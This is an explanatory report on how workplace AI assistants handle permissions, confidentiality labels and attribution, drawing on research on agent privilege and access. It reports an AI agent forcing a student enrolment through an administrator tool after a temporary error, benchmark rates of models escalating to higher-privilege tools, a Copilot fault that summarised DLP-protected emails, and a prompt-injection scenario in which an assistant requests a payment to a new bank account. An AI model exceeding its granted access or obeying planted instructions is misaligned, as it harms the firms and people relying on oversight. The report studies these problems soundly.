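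Nissenbaum speaks of norms instead of rules because norms can be unwritten, approximate or known only locally. For example, people don't ask their co-workers what they earn. When Priya's assistant found the salary spreadsheet, SharePoint had no rule against showing it to her, but most of her colleagues would have known not to look for it.

### Google's Team Agent

Google researchers found the same gap at their own company. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) studied Team Agent, an agent that joined employees' group chats and shared documents. It could summarise discussions, schedule meetings and file bug reports, sometimes without anyone asking. More than 20 teams used it over five months, and it gave over 11,000 responses.

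Three researchers who had not helped build the agent interviewed 17 users from 11 teams in June and July. They chose people with both good and bad opinions of it and didn't set out to measure how well it worked, so the study is good evidence of what can go wrong but not of how often it does.

Team Agent had its own account, as some security specialists recommend. An administrator in each team chose the folders, documents and bug lists the agent could open by default. Team members could then give it access to other files, or take access away, as they would with a colleague.

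One user had left an unfinished poster in the team's folder. When somebody asked how it was going, the user said it was looking good and they couldn't wait to show everyone. Team Agent then posted a link to the poster. The user was dismayed, because it wasn't ready.

The agent had permission to open the team's folder, and the people in the chat probably did too. But the poster's author had been relying on an unwritten understanding that colleagues leave a draft alone until its author shows it to them. In Nissenbaum's terms, the transmission principle was "when I say it's ready". Qadri and colleagues found that Team Agent also treated every file in a shared folder as equally current, and quoted old or speculative notes as though they were settled.

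Teams could stop the agent from reading a message, document or bug report by adding the tag "#NoAgent" to it. The tag would have protected the poster if its author had thought to add it beforehand. But the author objected only to the agent's sharing the poster, and the tag would also have stopped the agent from reading it to check a date or suggest a better title.

The developers themselves set another limit by preventing Team Agent from using its one-to-one conversations in group chats. This protected confidences but made the agent less useful. One user compared it with a human programme manager, whom people tell things in private that they wouldn't say in the group. A good manager can act on what they say without repeating it, but the limit prevented the agent from doing either.

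When a team used one copy of the agent with a single memory across several chats, people worried about what information it would carry from one chat to another. One person didn't want information from a group of 20 to reach a group of 1,500. Another wanted the agent to follow the team leaders' private chat and use "discretion" about what to mention elsewhere. People didn't yet trust it to do this, and some moved sensitive conversations about hiring to places it couldn't access. The agent then had less information about the team's work, and its users also had to decide where to hold each conversation.

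### Sensitivity labels and data loss prevention

Companies usually record context with sensitivity labels, which are marks such as "Confidential" on a document or email. According to Microsoft's *Learn about sensitivity labels*, a user can choose the label, the company can set a default, or software can add one when the content meets conditions that an administrator has chosen. A company can also require people to label a file before saving it or an email before sending it. By default, anyone who replaces a label with a less restrictive one has to give a reason, which administrators can read.

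The label stays with the file wherever it goes. An administrator can attach protections to the label, such as a watermark or encryption. Encryption can restrict who opens the file and what they do with it. For example, everyone at Priya's firm might be able to edit a contract, while a named group at the client can only view it.

A company can also write a data loss prevention (DLP) policy that keeps Microsoft 365 Copilot from using the contents of any file or email with a particular label, even when the user is allowed to open it. Microsoft says Copilot may still cite the item as a source.

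Suppose Priya's firm used Copilot and had such a policy for items labelled "Highly Confidential". If somebody put that label on the email with the walk-away price, Copilot couldn't pass the price on to the client, but it also couldn't use the price in a briefing for Priya's manager. The "#NoAgent" tag has the same drawback.

This drawback arises because a label is attached to a document, but appropriateness depends on the particular flow of information. The pricing email has the same label whether it is going to the manager or the client. The label also covers the whole email, so a delivery date that the client needs would get the same treatment as the price. A label mainly records one of Nissenbaum's five parameters, the type of information, and only roughly. Each item can have only one label from the company, and Microsoft has found that labels work noticeably less well when users have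 more than five main ones to choose from.

An assistant can also copy facts from a labelled document into a new one that may not carry the label. Microsoft partly addresses this in the parts of Copilot that support inheritance, where new content takes the most restrictive label among its sources. But according to Microsoft's *Classify and protect Copilot content with sensitivity labels*, labels don't apply directly to prompts or responses. Inheritance can also be too strict, because a summary may be harmless even when one of its sources is confidential.

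All this depends on people labelling the right things. IDM's *Copilot Gets Sensitive Data Guardrails in Purview* points out that DLP policies can't catch sensitive data that nobody has labelled. In its May 2026 test, Microsoft found that Copilot could read an unlabelled file containing the kind of data these policies look for, such as card numbers. Compulsory labelling produces more labels, but Microsoft warns that without training, people will often choose the wrong one.

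The Copilot policy has other gaps. It covers stored files only in SharePoint and OneDrive, and it excludes calendar invitations and emails sent before 2025. It also doesn't check the contents of files that Priya uploads to Copilot herself.

### The Copilot fault of January 2026

In January 2026, Copilot Chat was summarising some emails labelled confidential even though companies had policies to exclude them, according to *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (Underhill, 2026). Microsoft identified the problem on 21 January, blamed an error in its code and began releasing a fix in early February.

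The fault affected emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reported that inboxes seemed to be safe, but noted that threads in Sent Items usually include messages from other people.

Microsoft told ITPro that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". That is believable, since the users had written the labelled emails themselves. But GMX quotes a further statement in which Microsoft said Copilot is meant to leave protected content out and had failed to do so. Microsoft was therefore fixing behaviour that every access check had allowed, and that would not be a fault if an assistant should simply have its user's access.

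A company can have good reasons for such a policy. Priya may need to read a confidential draft, but if its contents appear in a summary of her week, she could forward them without remembering where they came from. Neither Underhill nor TechRadar describes a case of this happening, so the fault is better evidence of what companies want from these policies than of the harm caused when they fail.

### Other companies' assistants

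Microsoft's May 2026 test showed that a policy written for Copilot doesn't apply to other assistants. Marta couldn't fix this by adding Claude to the same policy, because Microsoft disables every other location in that policy once an administrator selects Copilot.

Encryption is more effective. Office 365 IT Pros reported in April that Claude could open any document it found unless a label had encrypted it. In May, Microsoft found that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all failed to decrypt an encrypted file, even for a user who was entitled to read it.

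The same test found two exceptions. When Microsoft added a policy against Copilot to an encrypted file, Claude did show a "content preview". This is strange, since a policy that applies only to Copilot shouldn't make a file easier for Claude to read, and Microsoft doesn't explain it. The other exception involved add-ins, which work inside a program such as Excel. The ChatGPT and Claude add-ins summarised the file when it was already open in the program, although its label didn't allow anyone to extract its contents.

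Microsoft tested only SharePoint files, so the results don't show what Claude would do with a labelled email like the one containing the walk-away price. Encrypting every important file would also be crude, because it would stop Claude from helping Priya with a contract she is allowed to read and copy. Copilot can be more flexible, because it checks whether the user has the right to copy from the encrypted file before using it.

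Companies can also monitor other assistants with Purview, Microsoft's data protection tools. Administrators can see who used Claude, when, and what kinds of content were involved. This can help them investigate a leak, but it doesn't prevent one. For ChatGPT, McDowell writes in *Extending Purview Into Enterprise Claude and Enterprise ChatGPT* that Purview receives conversations 24 hours late because of limits on OpenAI's side, and that the connection doesn't support labels or DLP. If Priya's assistant had revealed the price, the client would have had a day to use it before the conversation reached Purview.

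### The case for fixed rules

The main objection to relying on context is that a person or an AI has to judge it. A fixed rule produces the same result every time, and a company can test it before relying on it. If Marta revokes Mail.Send in Entra, she can tell an auditor that Claude can't send email through the connector, and the auditor can check. She couldn't promise that an assistant using its own judgement would never reveal a price. It might withhold the price in one conversation and hint at it in the next, and an auditor would have no written standard to compare them against.

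The Copilot fault supports this objection. A written rule failed, but Microsoft could recognise and correct the failure because the rule existed. If Copilot had used its own judgement about which emails to summarise, the same summaries might have looked like reasonable choices.

The Google study also supports this view. One user said that even the engineers sometimes couldn't tell which information to share widely and which to keep within the group. An agent can't reliably follow a norm if the people around it don't agree on what the norm is. Language models also make mistakes when the norm is clear. In simulations from *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (Ebead, Formanek and Leibo, 2026), they sometimes gave private details to the wrong person when somebody else had a real need for them.

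Established norms can also be unfair. Nissenbaum expects critics to say that many of them survive because they suit powerful people. The habit of not discussing pay, for instance, can help an employer underpay some staff. Nissenbaum presumes in favour of existing norms, but then tests them against the interests of the people affected, wider ethical values and the purposes of the context. People can argue for years about the results of such a test, so an assistant can't settle them while writing an email.

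However, people can write some context-dependent norms as exact rules, so relying on context doesn't always mean relying on judgement. *Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta and colleagues, 2006) puts norms of this kind into formal logic. Its rules can refer to the person the information is about and to what has already happened or must happen later. The paper contrasts these rules with role-based access control, the common method of giving people permissions according to their jobs. Nissenbaum quotes a US health privacy rule that lets patients receive their own psychotherapy notes only if the psychiatrist has already approved it. That rule is as definite as an OAuth scope, and it covers all five parameters.

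Nissenbaum also accepts that simpler rules can work in a limited setting. A hospital's access system has a known set of roles and record types, so its designers don't have to allow for every possible flow. Office email is much less limited, since Priya may write to almost anyone about almost anything.

Even so, her firm could write a useful rule for the medical leave, such as never telling anyone outside the firm about an employee's health. A person could handle the rare exceptions. A rule for the walk-away price is harder to write, because negotiating means gradually telling the client what the firm might accept. The firm could require a manager's approval before anyone reveals the price itself, but software applying that rule would have the same trouble with hints as Progent.

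## How finely existing permissions can be cut, and whether agents choose the smallest

A firm that can't write its norms into permissions could still use its existing permissions more carefully. The five views disagree about how much this would help. PAuth argues that no scope can describe a task, while MiniScope proposes picking the smallest set of scopes that covers one. The benefit depends on how narrow the available permissions are and whether the person or agent choosing among them picks a narrow one.

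### Permissions for mail and files

Microsoft and Google both publish lists of their permissions. These are the main ones for reading mail and files:

| Limit | Permission | What Priya's assistant could read |
|---|---|---|
| Message details only | Mail.ReadBasic (Microsoft), gmail.metadata (Google) | Who wrote to her and when, but not the text |
| Whole mailbox | Mail.Read (Microsoft), gmail.readonly (Google) | All her mail |
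| Chosen files | Files.SelectedOperations.Selected (Microsoft), drive.file (Google) | With Microsoft, files that somebody has opened to the assistant. With Google, files she creates or opens with it |
| One site | Sites.Selected (Microsoft) | Documents she can open on that site |
| One team | Resource-specific permissions (Microsoft) | That team's data in Teams |
| All files | Files.Read.All (Microsoft), drive.readonly (Google) | Every file she can open |

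Mail permissions offer a poor choice between message details alone and the whole mailbox. With message details alone, the assistant could tell Priya that the client wrote on Tuesday, but not what the client wanted. Neither company has a permission for mail from one client. Google does have permissions that let add-ons, small programs that run inside Gmail, view messages only while the add-on is running.

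Google also treats reading as more sensitive than sending. *Restricted Scopes* puts gmail.metadata in the same tightly controlled class as permission to read whole messages, and puts permission to send mail in a less strict one. This ranking suits an application that might copy a mailbox, but it fits the renewal email less well, because the client learns nothing until the assistant sends something.

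File permissions offer more choice. Microsoft has one, Files.Read.Selected, that covers only the files a user picks and expires several hours later, which is close to what supporters of task-scoped authority want. But it is a preview feature for Office 365 file handlers, programs that work with particular file types, and Microsoft tells developers not to use it to call Graph directly.

### One site, folder or file at a time

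The permissions in the table with "Selected" in their names work differently from other scopes. When an administrator consents to Files.Read.All, the application can use it immediately. Consent to a Selected scope gives no access at first. Microsoft requires three steps:

1. An administrator consents to the scope in Entra.
2. Somebody with enough control over the site, folder or file grants the application a role there, such as read or write.
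3. The application presents a token that contains the scope, and SharePoint looks for the grant.

If the permission is delegated, SharePoint checks the user's own rights as well as the assistant's. A grant on a folder covers every file in it, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *How to Use Scoped Graph Permissions to Access SharePoint Files* (2026). Suppose Marta gives Priya's assistant read access to the contracts folder. The assistant could open the draft contract in that folder but not the salary spreadsheet stored elsewhere, even though Priya can open both. For files, today's permissions can take a firm much of the way to least privilege.

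Each grant records an application, a resource and a role, but no user or task. Marta's grant would therefore apply to every user of the assistant who can open the folder, and it would last until somebody removed it. A grant on a folder or file also stops that item from inheriting permissions from the site above it, and Microsoft limits how many such exceptions a firm can have.

A narrow permission can also be harder to get than a broad one. In Microsoft's list of permissions, the delegated form of Files.SelectedOperations.Selected requires an administrator's consent, but the delegated form of Files.Read.All does not. Microsoft's 2025 defaults partly correct this by also sending requests for broad file access to an administrator.

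Even very fine permissions have to change as the work changes. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub. One common type of token lets it use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can reach. Summarising the open issues in one repository takes only two read-only tools. GitHub offers a finer token for that task, but the user might next ask the assistant to fix a failing build, which requires permission to change code.

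### Why Claude needs to search every site

Marta couldn't use the contracts-folder arrangement with Claude because Anthropic's connector relies on a tenant-wide search. A Selected permission suits an application whose sites or files are chosen in advance. Priya asks about the renewal without saying where the draft is, so Claude has to search for it, and Graph's search function needs a broad permission such as Sites.Read.All. Michal Kubis, a reader commenting on a Microsoft (2024) blog post, reported that search didn't work with Sites.Selected alone, and that an application with both permissions searched everywhere. This is expected, because permissions add up and Sites.Read.All already covers every site.

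Anthropic could presumably build a connector that looked through a list of approved sites without using search, though it would probably be slower and miss more. For now, a firm can let Claude search every site its user can open, hide particular sites from search, or revoke Sites.Read.All and lose access to SharePoint.

### What Google Marketplace apps request and need

Coarse permissions matter more when applications need only part of the data those permissions cover. Li, Tian and Jin (2026) found in *OAuthHub* that 50 of 62 applications (81%) in Google's Workspace Marketplace request more data than they need. The researchers chose popular and obscure applications from every category, installed them by hand, and stopped when ten in a row had added no new type of data.

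The note-taking app Notability asks for broad permission to change files in Google Drive, though it needs access only to certain folders or file types. AwardWallet, a travel tool, needs to read flight confirmations, but the only Gmail permission that allows this covers all of a user's mail.

Two of the researchers used each application's description to judge which permissions it needed, because they couldn't see the source code. A vague description could make a necessary permission look excessive. The 81% figure also doesn't separate developers who asked for too much from those who had no narrower option. But unlike Longo and colleagues' comparison with peers, the method can detect excessive permissions that all similar applications share.

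Of the 62 applications studied, seven needed data only at installation, 36 when the user did something, and 19 on a schedule. So 43 did not need access while the user was away, though OAuth commonly gives it to them.

Li and colleagues built a tool that fetches the data to the user's own computer or phone, removes what the application doesn't need and passes the rest to it. A similar filter could give Priya's assistant only the mail from one client, without Microsoft or Google having to change anything. But the application's developer has to support the tool, and a developer who profits from the extra data has little reason to do so.

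### When no grant is the smallest

Choosing the smallest set of permissions is harder when permissions overlap. Claude's connector requests both Mail.Read and Mail.Read.Shared, which Microsoft says covers the user's own mail as well as shared mail. If Marta revoked only Mail.Read, Claude's email tools would stop working, but the connector would still have a permission that covers Priya's messages.

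Sometimes overlap means that a task has no single smallest set. In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, published in October 2026, Xin Xu looked for such cases in the tables where Microsoft and Google list what each permission allows. Xu calls a set of permissions a grant. If *M*(*s*) is the set of operations that permission *s* allows, the footprint of grant *F* is everything its permissions allow between them:

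*A*(*F*) = ⋃ *M*(*s*), for every *s* in *F*

A task *T* is also a set of operations. A grant is sufficient if its footprint covers the task:

*T* ⊆ *A*(*F*)

A sufficient grant *F* is minimal if no other sufficient grant *G* has a footprint that lies strictly inside *F*'s:

there is no sufficient *G* with *A*(*G*) ⊂ *A*(*F*)

Suppose a task needs only operation 1. One permission allows operations 1, 2 and 3, and another allows 1 and 4. Each allows an operation that the other doesn't, so neither is strictly narrower. Both grants are minimal, and the task has no single smallest one. MiniScope would choose the second because it allows fewer operations, but operation 4 could do more harm than 2 and 3 together.

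Xu found that this is common in Graph and rare at Google:

| Source of the tasks | Tasks | No single smallest grant |
|---|---|---|
| Graph, delegated permissions for work accounts | 493 | 29.8% |
| Graph, application permissions | 450 | 30.7% |
| Graph, delegated permissions for personal accounts | 24 | 33.3% |
| Google, one task per type of resource | 2,822 | 3.2% |

Xu generated these tasks from the vendors' tables and did not observe them in use. A Graph task, for instance, is a group of 2 to 12 operations whose addresses begin the same way. An assistant that mostly reads mail might have a rate much lower than 30%, or a higher one, and no public record shows what real agents request. The same conflicts also recur, with the 147 affected tasks in the first row coming from only 51 distinct sets of competing grants.

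In Xu's most striking example, an application needs to list and create permission grants in Entra. Two application permissions are each minimal for this task. Directory.ReadWrite.All reaches 355 endpoints (separate operations in Graph), while DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All reaches 11. Because each permission allows something the other doesn't, they share at most 10 endpoints, so the larger one allows at least 345 operations that the smaller one doesn't.

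Microsoft rates permissions from 1 to 4 by how privileged they are. It gives both of these a 4, which is understandable because either one lets an application grant further access. But an administrator or agent relying on the rating would see no reason to prefer the one that reaches 11 endpoints.

Microsoft's scale gives the same level to 67.4% of competing pairs among delegated permissions for work accounts, and to 74.4% among application permissions. Much of this is because the scale is coarse in general. It also gives the same level to about 61% of pairs in which one permission's footprint does lie inside the other's.

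Most people would choose a permission that reaches 11 endpoints over one that reaches 355, but the choice is harder when the option that reaches fewer endpoints can change more. For example, an agent that manages application registrations on a user's behalf could use Application.ReadWrite.All, which reaches 243 endpoints, 153 of which change something. It could instead combine AppRegistration.Create with Directory.Read.All, which together reach 297 endpoints, only 20 of which change anything. A firm might prefer the first option if it worries more about leaks, or the second if it worries more about damage.

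Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the access. Vendors could also remove any conflict between competing grants by adding a permission for only the operations those grants share. Google's narrower scopes help explain its much lower rate.

Google's scopes also suit agents that ask for permissions as they go. Xu simulated 23,448 jobs in which an agent took the narrowest minimal grant available at each step. In at least 98.8% of them, the agent finished with a grant that was minimal for the whole job.

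### Six models choosing from a list

Xu then gave six frontier models from six companies 285 Graph tasks. For each task, Xu gave the model a shuffled list of sufficient grants, some minimal and some larger, and told it to choose the one that added the least authority. The models chose a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions.

The agents did less well at choosing among the minimal grants, taking the one with the fewest operations 74.1% of the time. Besides the number of operations, Xu compared the grants by how many operations changed something, how many services they reached and whether they included administrative powers. In 22.1% of decisions, another grant was at least as good as the chosen one on all four measures and better on at least one.

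In a separate test where every option was minimal, the models chose the narrowest 54.6% of the time when they saw only the permissions' names, and 79.9% of the time when they also saw how many operations each grant allowed. An assistant that requests a scope normally sees only its name.

### What agents do when a tool fails

Results were much worse on ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated tasks. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave an agent six tools for each task, three with ordinary privileges and three with higher ones. Any of the six could complete the task alone. The first call to each ordinary tool returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection, but a second call would succeed. The higher-privilege tools worked on the first call.

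Six of the 11 models tested as agents used a higher-privilege tool in more than 30% of tasks before they had tried all three ordinary ones.

In one task, an agent running Qwen3-4B, a small model, had to enrol a student in a biology course. It tried the normal enrolment tool and got a message that the service was briefly unreachable and that it should try again. It then used an administrator's tool to force the enrolment through without the usual checks, although two other ordinary tools were available.

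In October, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran the same tasks on eight models in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* They also tried telling the agent to prefer the least privilege and to retry a failed tool first. The table shows seven of the models. Its first three columns of figures use Yang and colleagues' measure, and the last counts any use of a higher-privilege tool.

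| Model | Yang and colleagues | Parkinson and colleagues | With the instruction | Any use, without the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 1.5% | 0.7% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.7% | 1.5% | 16.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0% | 18.0% | 3.9% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 18.6% | 5.0% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 38.4% | 9.9% | 77.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 12.9% | 7.9% | 12.9% |
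| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 56.6% | 29.8% | 70.4% |

Llama's rate fell sharply in the second study, partly because it often responded to an error by calling a tool that didn't exist. The makers of all these models have since released newer ones, so the figures are better evidence of what leads agents to choose greater privileges than of how often current agents do so.

Tool failures are the main reason these results look much worse than Xu's. When Parkinson and colleagues let every tool work the first time, Qwen3-8B used a higher-privilege tool in only 8.1% of tasks, and the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B did so in 6.1%. When tools failed, the models turned to a higher-privilege tool too early in 56.6% and 63.4% of tasks, respectively. Parkinson and colleagues ran this comparison only on the small models, but Yang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in GPT-5.2. It chose a higher-privilege tool first in five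 tasks, after one tool had failed in 13 tasks, and after two had failed in 35.

The instructions also differed. Xu asked models to minimise authority, while ToolPrivBench asked its models to finish a job and didn't mention privilege. Adding a least-privilege instruction cut Qwen3-30B-A3B's rate from 63.4% to 21.3%. Xu's six models may also have been stronger, since ToolPrivBench included several small ones.

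The two studies also test different abilities. Yang and colleagues discarded any task in which it was unclear which tools had more privilege, so ToolPrivBench leaves out choices like the one between 243 and 297 endpoints. The models in Xu's study never had to decide what to do when something broke. Priya's assistant might have to make both kinds of decision.

General safety training doesn't reliably reduce agents' use of higher-privilege tools. Yang and colleagues tested two models before and after training them to refuse harmful requests. The training succeeded at that, but one model's use of higher-privilege tools fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%, and the other's rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training that specifically targeted least privilege did better, lowering Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%.

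The table's last column shows a weakness in the benchmark's measure. It stops counting higher-privilege tool use after an agent has tried each of the three ordinary tools once, even though all three would work on a second attempt. Kimi K2.5 usually tried all three and then used a higher-privilege tool.

Labelling each tool with its privilege level similarly led several models to try more of the ordinary tools first, but they still ended up using a higher-privilege one. Combining the labels with the instruction worked better, but Kimi K2.5 still used a higher-privilege tool in 57.0% of tasks.

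Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed more restraint, but without the instruction it completed only 19.9% of the tasks. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. The instruction made it retry more often, which raised its completion rate to 32.0%. An assistant that gives up is safer for a firm than one that forces its way past errors, but employees who need the work done may ask for an assistant with broader permissions.

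## Who sent the message: attributing an assistant's actions

Even an assistant with narrow permissions usually acts through its user's account. When Priya's assistant emails Lena, the client's contract manager, the message comes from Priya's address, and Lena will probably assume that Priya wrote it. This fits the view that an assistant is an extension of its user and should have exactly the same access. Some specialists would instead give an agent its own account so that its actions appear under its own name.

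The firm could hold Priya responsible for the email and still make it clear that software sent it. Lena, the firm's auditors and the mail service each have a reason to know this, but get their information in different ways.

### What the recipient sees

As of November 2026, Anthropic adds a header to emails that Claude sends through its Microsoft 365 connector, identifying them as agent-initiated. Headers are lines of information that come before an email's text. Mail programs display a few, such as From and Subject, and normally hide the rest. Lena could find Anthropic's header by opening the message's full source, but she would have to know how and have a reason to look.

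Software can read the header more easily. Marta, the firm's administrator, could probably set the mail server to look for it and add a visible line, such as "Sent by an AI assistant for Priya", before the message leaves.

The header shows who sent an email, which may not be who wrote it. Claude can send an existing draft, so an email that Priya wrote would have the header if Claude sent it. If Claude wrote the draft and Priya pressed Send, the email presumably wouldn't have the header.

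Anthropic doesn't currently tag the Teams messages Claude sends or the changes it makes to files and calendars. Claude could tell one of Priya's colleagues on Teams that she agrees to a discount, or decline a meeting for her, and Anthropic would add nothing to show that Claude had done it.

Companies faced a similar problem long before AI, because managers let secretaries send their mail. Microsoft's *Manage permissions for recipients in Exchange Online* describes two permissions for this. With "Send as", the message looks as if the mailbox's owner sent it. With "Send on behalf", the From line gives both names, such as "Owen on behalf of Priya", and replies go to Priya. If Owen has both permissions, Exchange always uses "Send as", so Marta would have to remove "Send as" to make his role visible.

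Even with "Send on behalf", some recipients may not see the "sent on behalf" wording, depending on their mail software. The evidence here is only one user's report, in the Outlook user forum thread *Outlook/O365 "sent on behalf" behaviour*, that an iPhone's mail app and Google-hosted accounts didn't show it.

Claude's connector sends mail as Priya, so most readers see the same result as with "Send as". To use "Send on behalf", an assistant would need its own account, such as one from Entra Agent ID, and Exchange would have to accept that account as a delegate.

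In Slack, the workplace chat service, the name on an app's message depends on the type of token the app uses. According to *Bot and user tokens explained* (Ussery, 2026), an app that posts with a bot token appears under its own name, while one that posts with a user token appears under the person's name. Both types of token can carry chat:write, the permission to post. Ussery recommends bot tokens for most purposes, partly because an app that relies on one person's token breaks when that person's account closes.

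Claude Tag, a version of Claude for Slack that is in public beta, uses both approaches. According to Anthropic, Claude Tag posts as Claude in channels and reaches other systems through dedicated service accounts. In a one-to-one conversation, it works through the user's own account, and most of what it does appears under the user's name. Code changes it proposes on GitHub, however, always appear under the name of Claude's GitHub app.

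| How the message or change is made | Who appears to have made it |
|---|---|
| Claude's connector sends an email | Priya, with a header that most readers won't see |
| Claude's connector posts in Teams or edits a file | Priya, with no tag from Anthropic |
| A delegate uses "Send as" | The mailbox's owner |
| A delegate uses "Send on behalf" | Both, if the recipient's mail program shows it |
| A Slack app uses a user token | The user |
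| A Slack app uses a bot token | The app |
| Claude Tag posts in a channel | Claude |

Claude Tag is clearly labeled in channels, but anyone in a channel can use the access an administrator has given Claude there. Shared access of this kind is how Owen, the contractor, got the walk-away price from the renewals agent. A firm using Claude Tag would have to keep the pricing folder out of any channel Owen could join.

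### What the audit log records

An auditor needs to know who did what, often weeks later. The entries that Anthropic describes in Microsoft's audit log give the time, user, operation and resource for each call. Suppose Priya's assistant opens the salary spreadsheet on Tuesday while answering a question about something else, and Priya opens it herself on Wednesday. Those four details would look like this:

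| Detail | The assistant's call | Priya's own call |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Tuesday, 10:04 | Wednesday, 15:20 |
| User | Priya | Priya |
| Operation | Read file | Read file |
| Resource | Salary spreadsheet | Salary spreadsheet |

With only these details, Marta couldn't tell the two calls apart. Priya couldn't show that the assistant had opened the file on Tuesday, and she could falsely blame the assistant for what she did herself on Wednesday.

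Services often log an agent's calls in the same way as the user's own, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for signing in. The paper doesn't measure how often this happens.

Marta may have other evidence, such as a record in Microsoft's log of the application that made the call. Claude's requests also come from Anthropic's network addresses, and Anthropic logs each use of a tool as well as keeping the results in stored chats. By matching the times, an investigator could probably link Tuesday's entry to a particular chat and see what Priya had asked. But this takes much more work than reading one log, and some of the records belong to another company.

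Slack makes the auditor's job easier. Its server for AI assistants acts with a person's user token, but it accepts only assistants that have a registered Slack app with a fixed ID. Slack ties each request to that app in its logs and has separate audit entries for activity through this server. Priya's colleagues could therefore see her name on a message, while an auditor could see which app sent it.

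South wants each log entry to name the person who authorised an action and the agent instance that carried it out. The instance matters because, as Otsuka and colleagues point out, thousands of copies of the same agent can run at once. If an entry read only "Claude, for Priya", Marta couldn't tell which of Priya's chats or scheduled tasks had opened the spreadsheet.

### Impersonation and delegation in tokens

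A service identifies its caller mainly from the access token. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) distinguishes two ways for one party to use another's authority. In impersonation, the service can't tell the agent from the user. In delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token shows that the agent is acting for the user.

The difference can come down to one field. Here is a simplified token that lets an assistant send mail for Priya:

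```
{
  "sub": "priya",
  "aud": "mail-service",
  "scope": "send-mail",
  "act": { "sub": "priyas-assistant" }
}
```

The first "sub", short for subject, identifies the person whose authority the token carries. "aud" identifies the service that should accept it, and "scope" lists what it allows. "act" identifies the actor, the party using Priya's authority. Without "act", the token would identify only Priya to the mail service.

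To get a token like this, an application sends the authorisation server one token that identifies Priya and another that identifies the assistant. If it sends only Priya's, the new token can't show that the assistant is acting for her. Even if it sends both, the server decides whether the new token names the assistant. A token can also list who may act for Priya in a field called "may_act", and the server can use that list to turn down other agents.

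The "act" field can also record a chain. If Priya's assistant passes a job to the document agent, the new token names the document agent as the current actor and nests the assistant inside as the previous one. But Jones and colleagues require the service to base its decision only on the current actor and the token's main fields, and to treat earlier actors as informational. If Marta discovered that an attacker had taken over one agent and was passing requests through others, the nested names would help her trace those requests. A service following the standard still couldn't refuse a request just because the compromised agent appeared earlier in the chain.

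### How services recognise an agent

Ordinary OAuth partly identifies the caller to a service, because each registered application has a client ID. South accepts this ID as one way for a token to identify the agent. McGuinness (2026) argues in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that the ID isn't enough, because one registration can cover many agents and a request can pass through other services on the way. For example, Claude's connector can serve a chat that Priya is watching or a task she scheduled for the night, and the client ID wouldn't show which one sent an email.

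McGuinness's draft would require the "act" field to show which organisation's naming system the agent's identifier belongs to, and recommends adding a type such as "ai_agent". A service with different rules for different types would treat an actor without a type as unknown and should apply its stricter rules, which reduces the incentive to omit the type. However, an agent whose token has no "act" field would still look like the user.

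The draft, which was due to expire on 1 November 2026, doesn't determine which agents may act for which people. An earlier proposal, the IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (2025), would record in the token how authority passed from the user to the agent through an application.

Services can't yet count on getting this information. *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) reported that OAuth has no standard field for marking a request as coming from an automated agent. The "act" field doesn't do this by itself, because the actor could be a person, such as the administrator in one of Jones and colleagues' examples.

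Without such a field, services have to guess who is acting from unusual traffic or from what the calling software reports about itself. Chen and colleagues describe a user, Charlie, whose research agent downloads hundreds of papers from a database he subscribes to. The database can't recognise the agent, so it treats the traffic as an attack and locks Charlie's account. If the agent had identified itself reliably, the database could have slowed it down without affecting Charlie's own access.

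Charlie's database later adds an AI feature that summarises his saved papers. He might let that feature read them but not an outside agent, or the reverse. Chen and colleagues say he should be able to decide separately for each. Priya's firm has a similar choice about Copilot, which is part of Microsoft 365, and Claude, which is an outside agent.

Better tokens would also not cover agents that operate a web browser as a person does. South explains that such an agent clicks through the same pages as its user and bypasses the controls built for software. The Web Bot Auth proposal would have agents sign their web requests so that a site could verify where they came from. Large web companies, including Cloudflare, support it, but it is meant to identify agents on the open web and doesn't limit what they may do inside an account.

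### What attribution can do

If Claude's email gives Lena the walk-away price, a label can't undo the disclosure. Some of Anthropic's other safeguards can block an action in advance. For example, Anthropic limits how many emails Claude sends for each user and how many people receive them, and Claude's tools for writing email reject attachments. But none of these would stop Claude from revealing a price in the text of a single email. Only a check before sending, such as asking Priya to confirm, could do that.

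Attribution is more useful afterwards. If the log shows which actions the assistant took, Marta can tell whether to correct the assistant's settings or talk to Priya. Attribution may also deter people from misusing an assistant. Priya would be less likely to search for her colleagues' pay if she knew she couldn't blame the search on the assistant. South says that audit trails discourage malicious actions by agents too, but offers no evidence. The claim seems doubtful for prompt injection, since an agent that mistakes a planted instruction for a real one isn't trying to avoid getting caught.

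A visible label can also help a recipient decide how far to trust a message. Suppose a planted instruction leads Priya's assistant to ask a colleague in finance to pay an invoice into a new bank account. The request comes from Priya's real account, so checking the sender's address wouldn't reveal the problem. If the message were labeled as sent by an assistant, the colleague would have a reason to phone Priya first. On Teams, Claude's message would have no such label.

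In Jones and colleagues' account of delegation, the agent acts as the user's representative. Priya gave the assistant the job and her firm gave it the access, so they remain answerable for the email even if it carries the assistant's name.

### The case against labelling everything

If most office email passes through an assistant at some point, labeling every message could soon lead Lena to ignore the label, even on the few messages where it should make her cautious. A label based on who pressed Send would also mislead her about who wrote the text, as Claude's header can.

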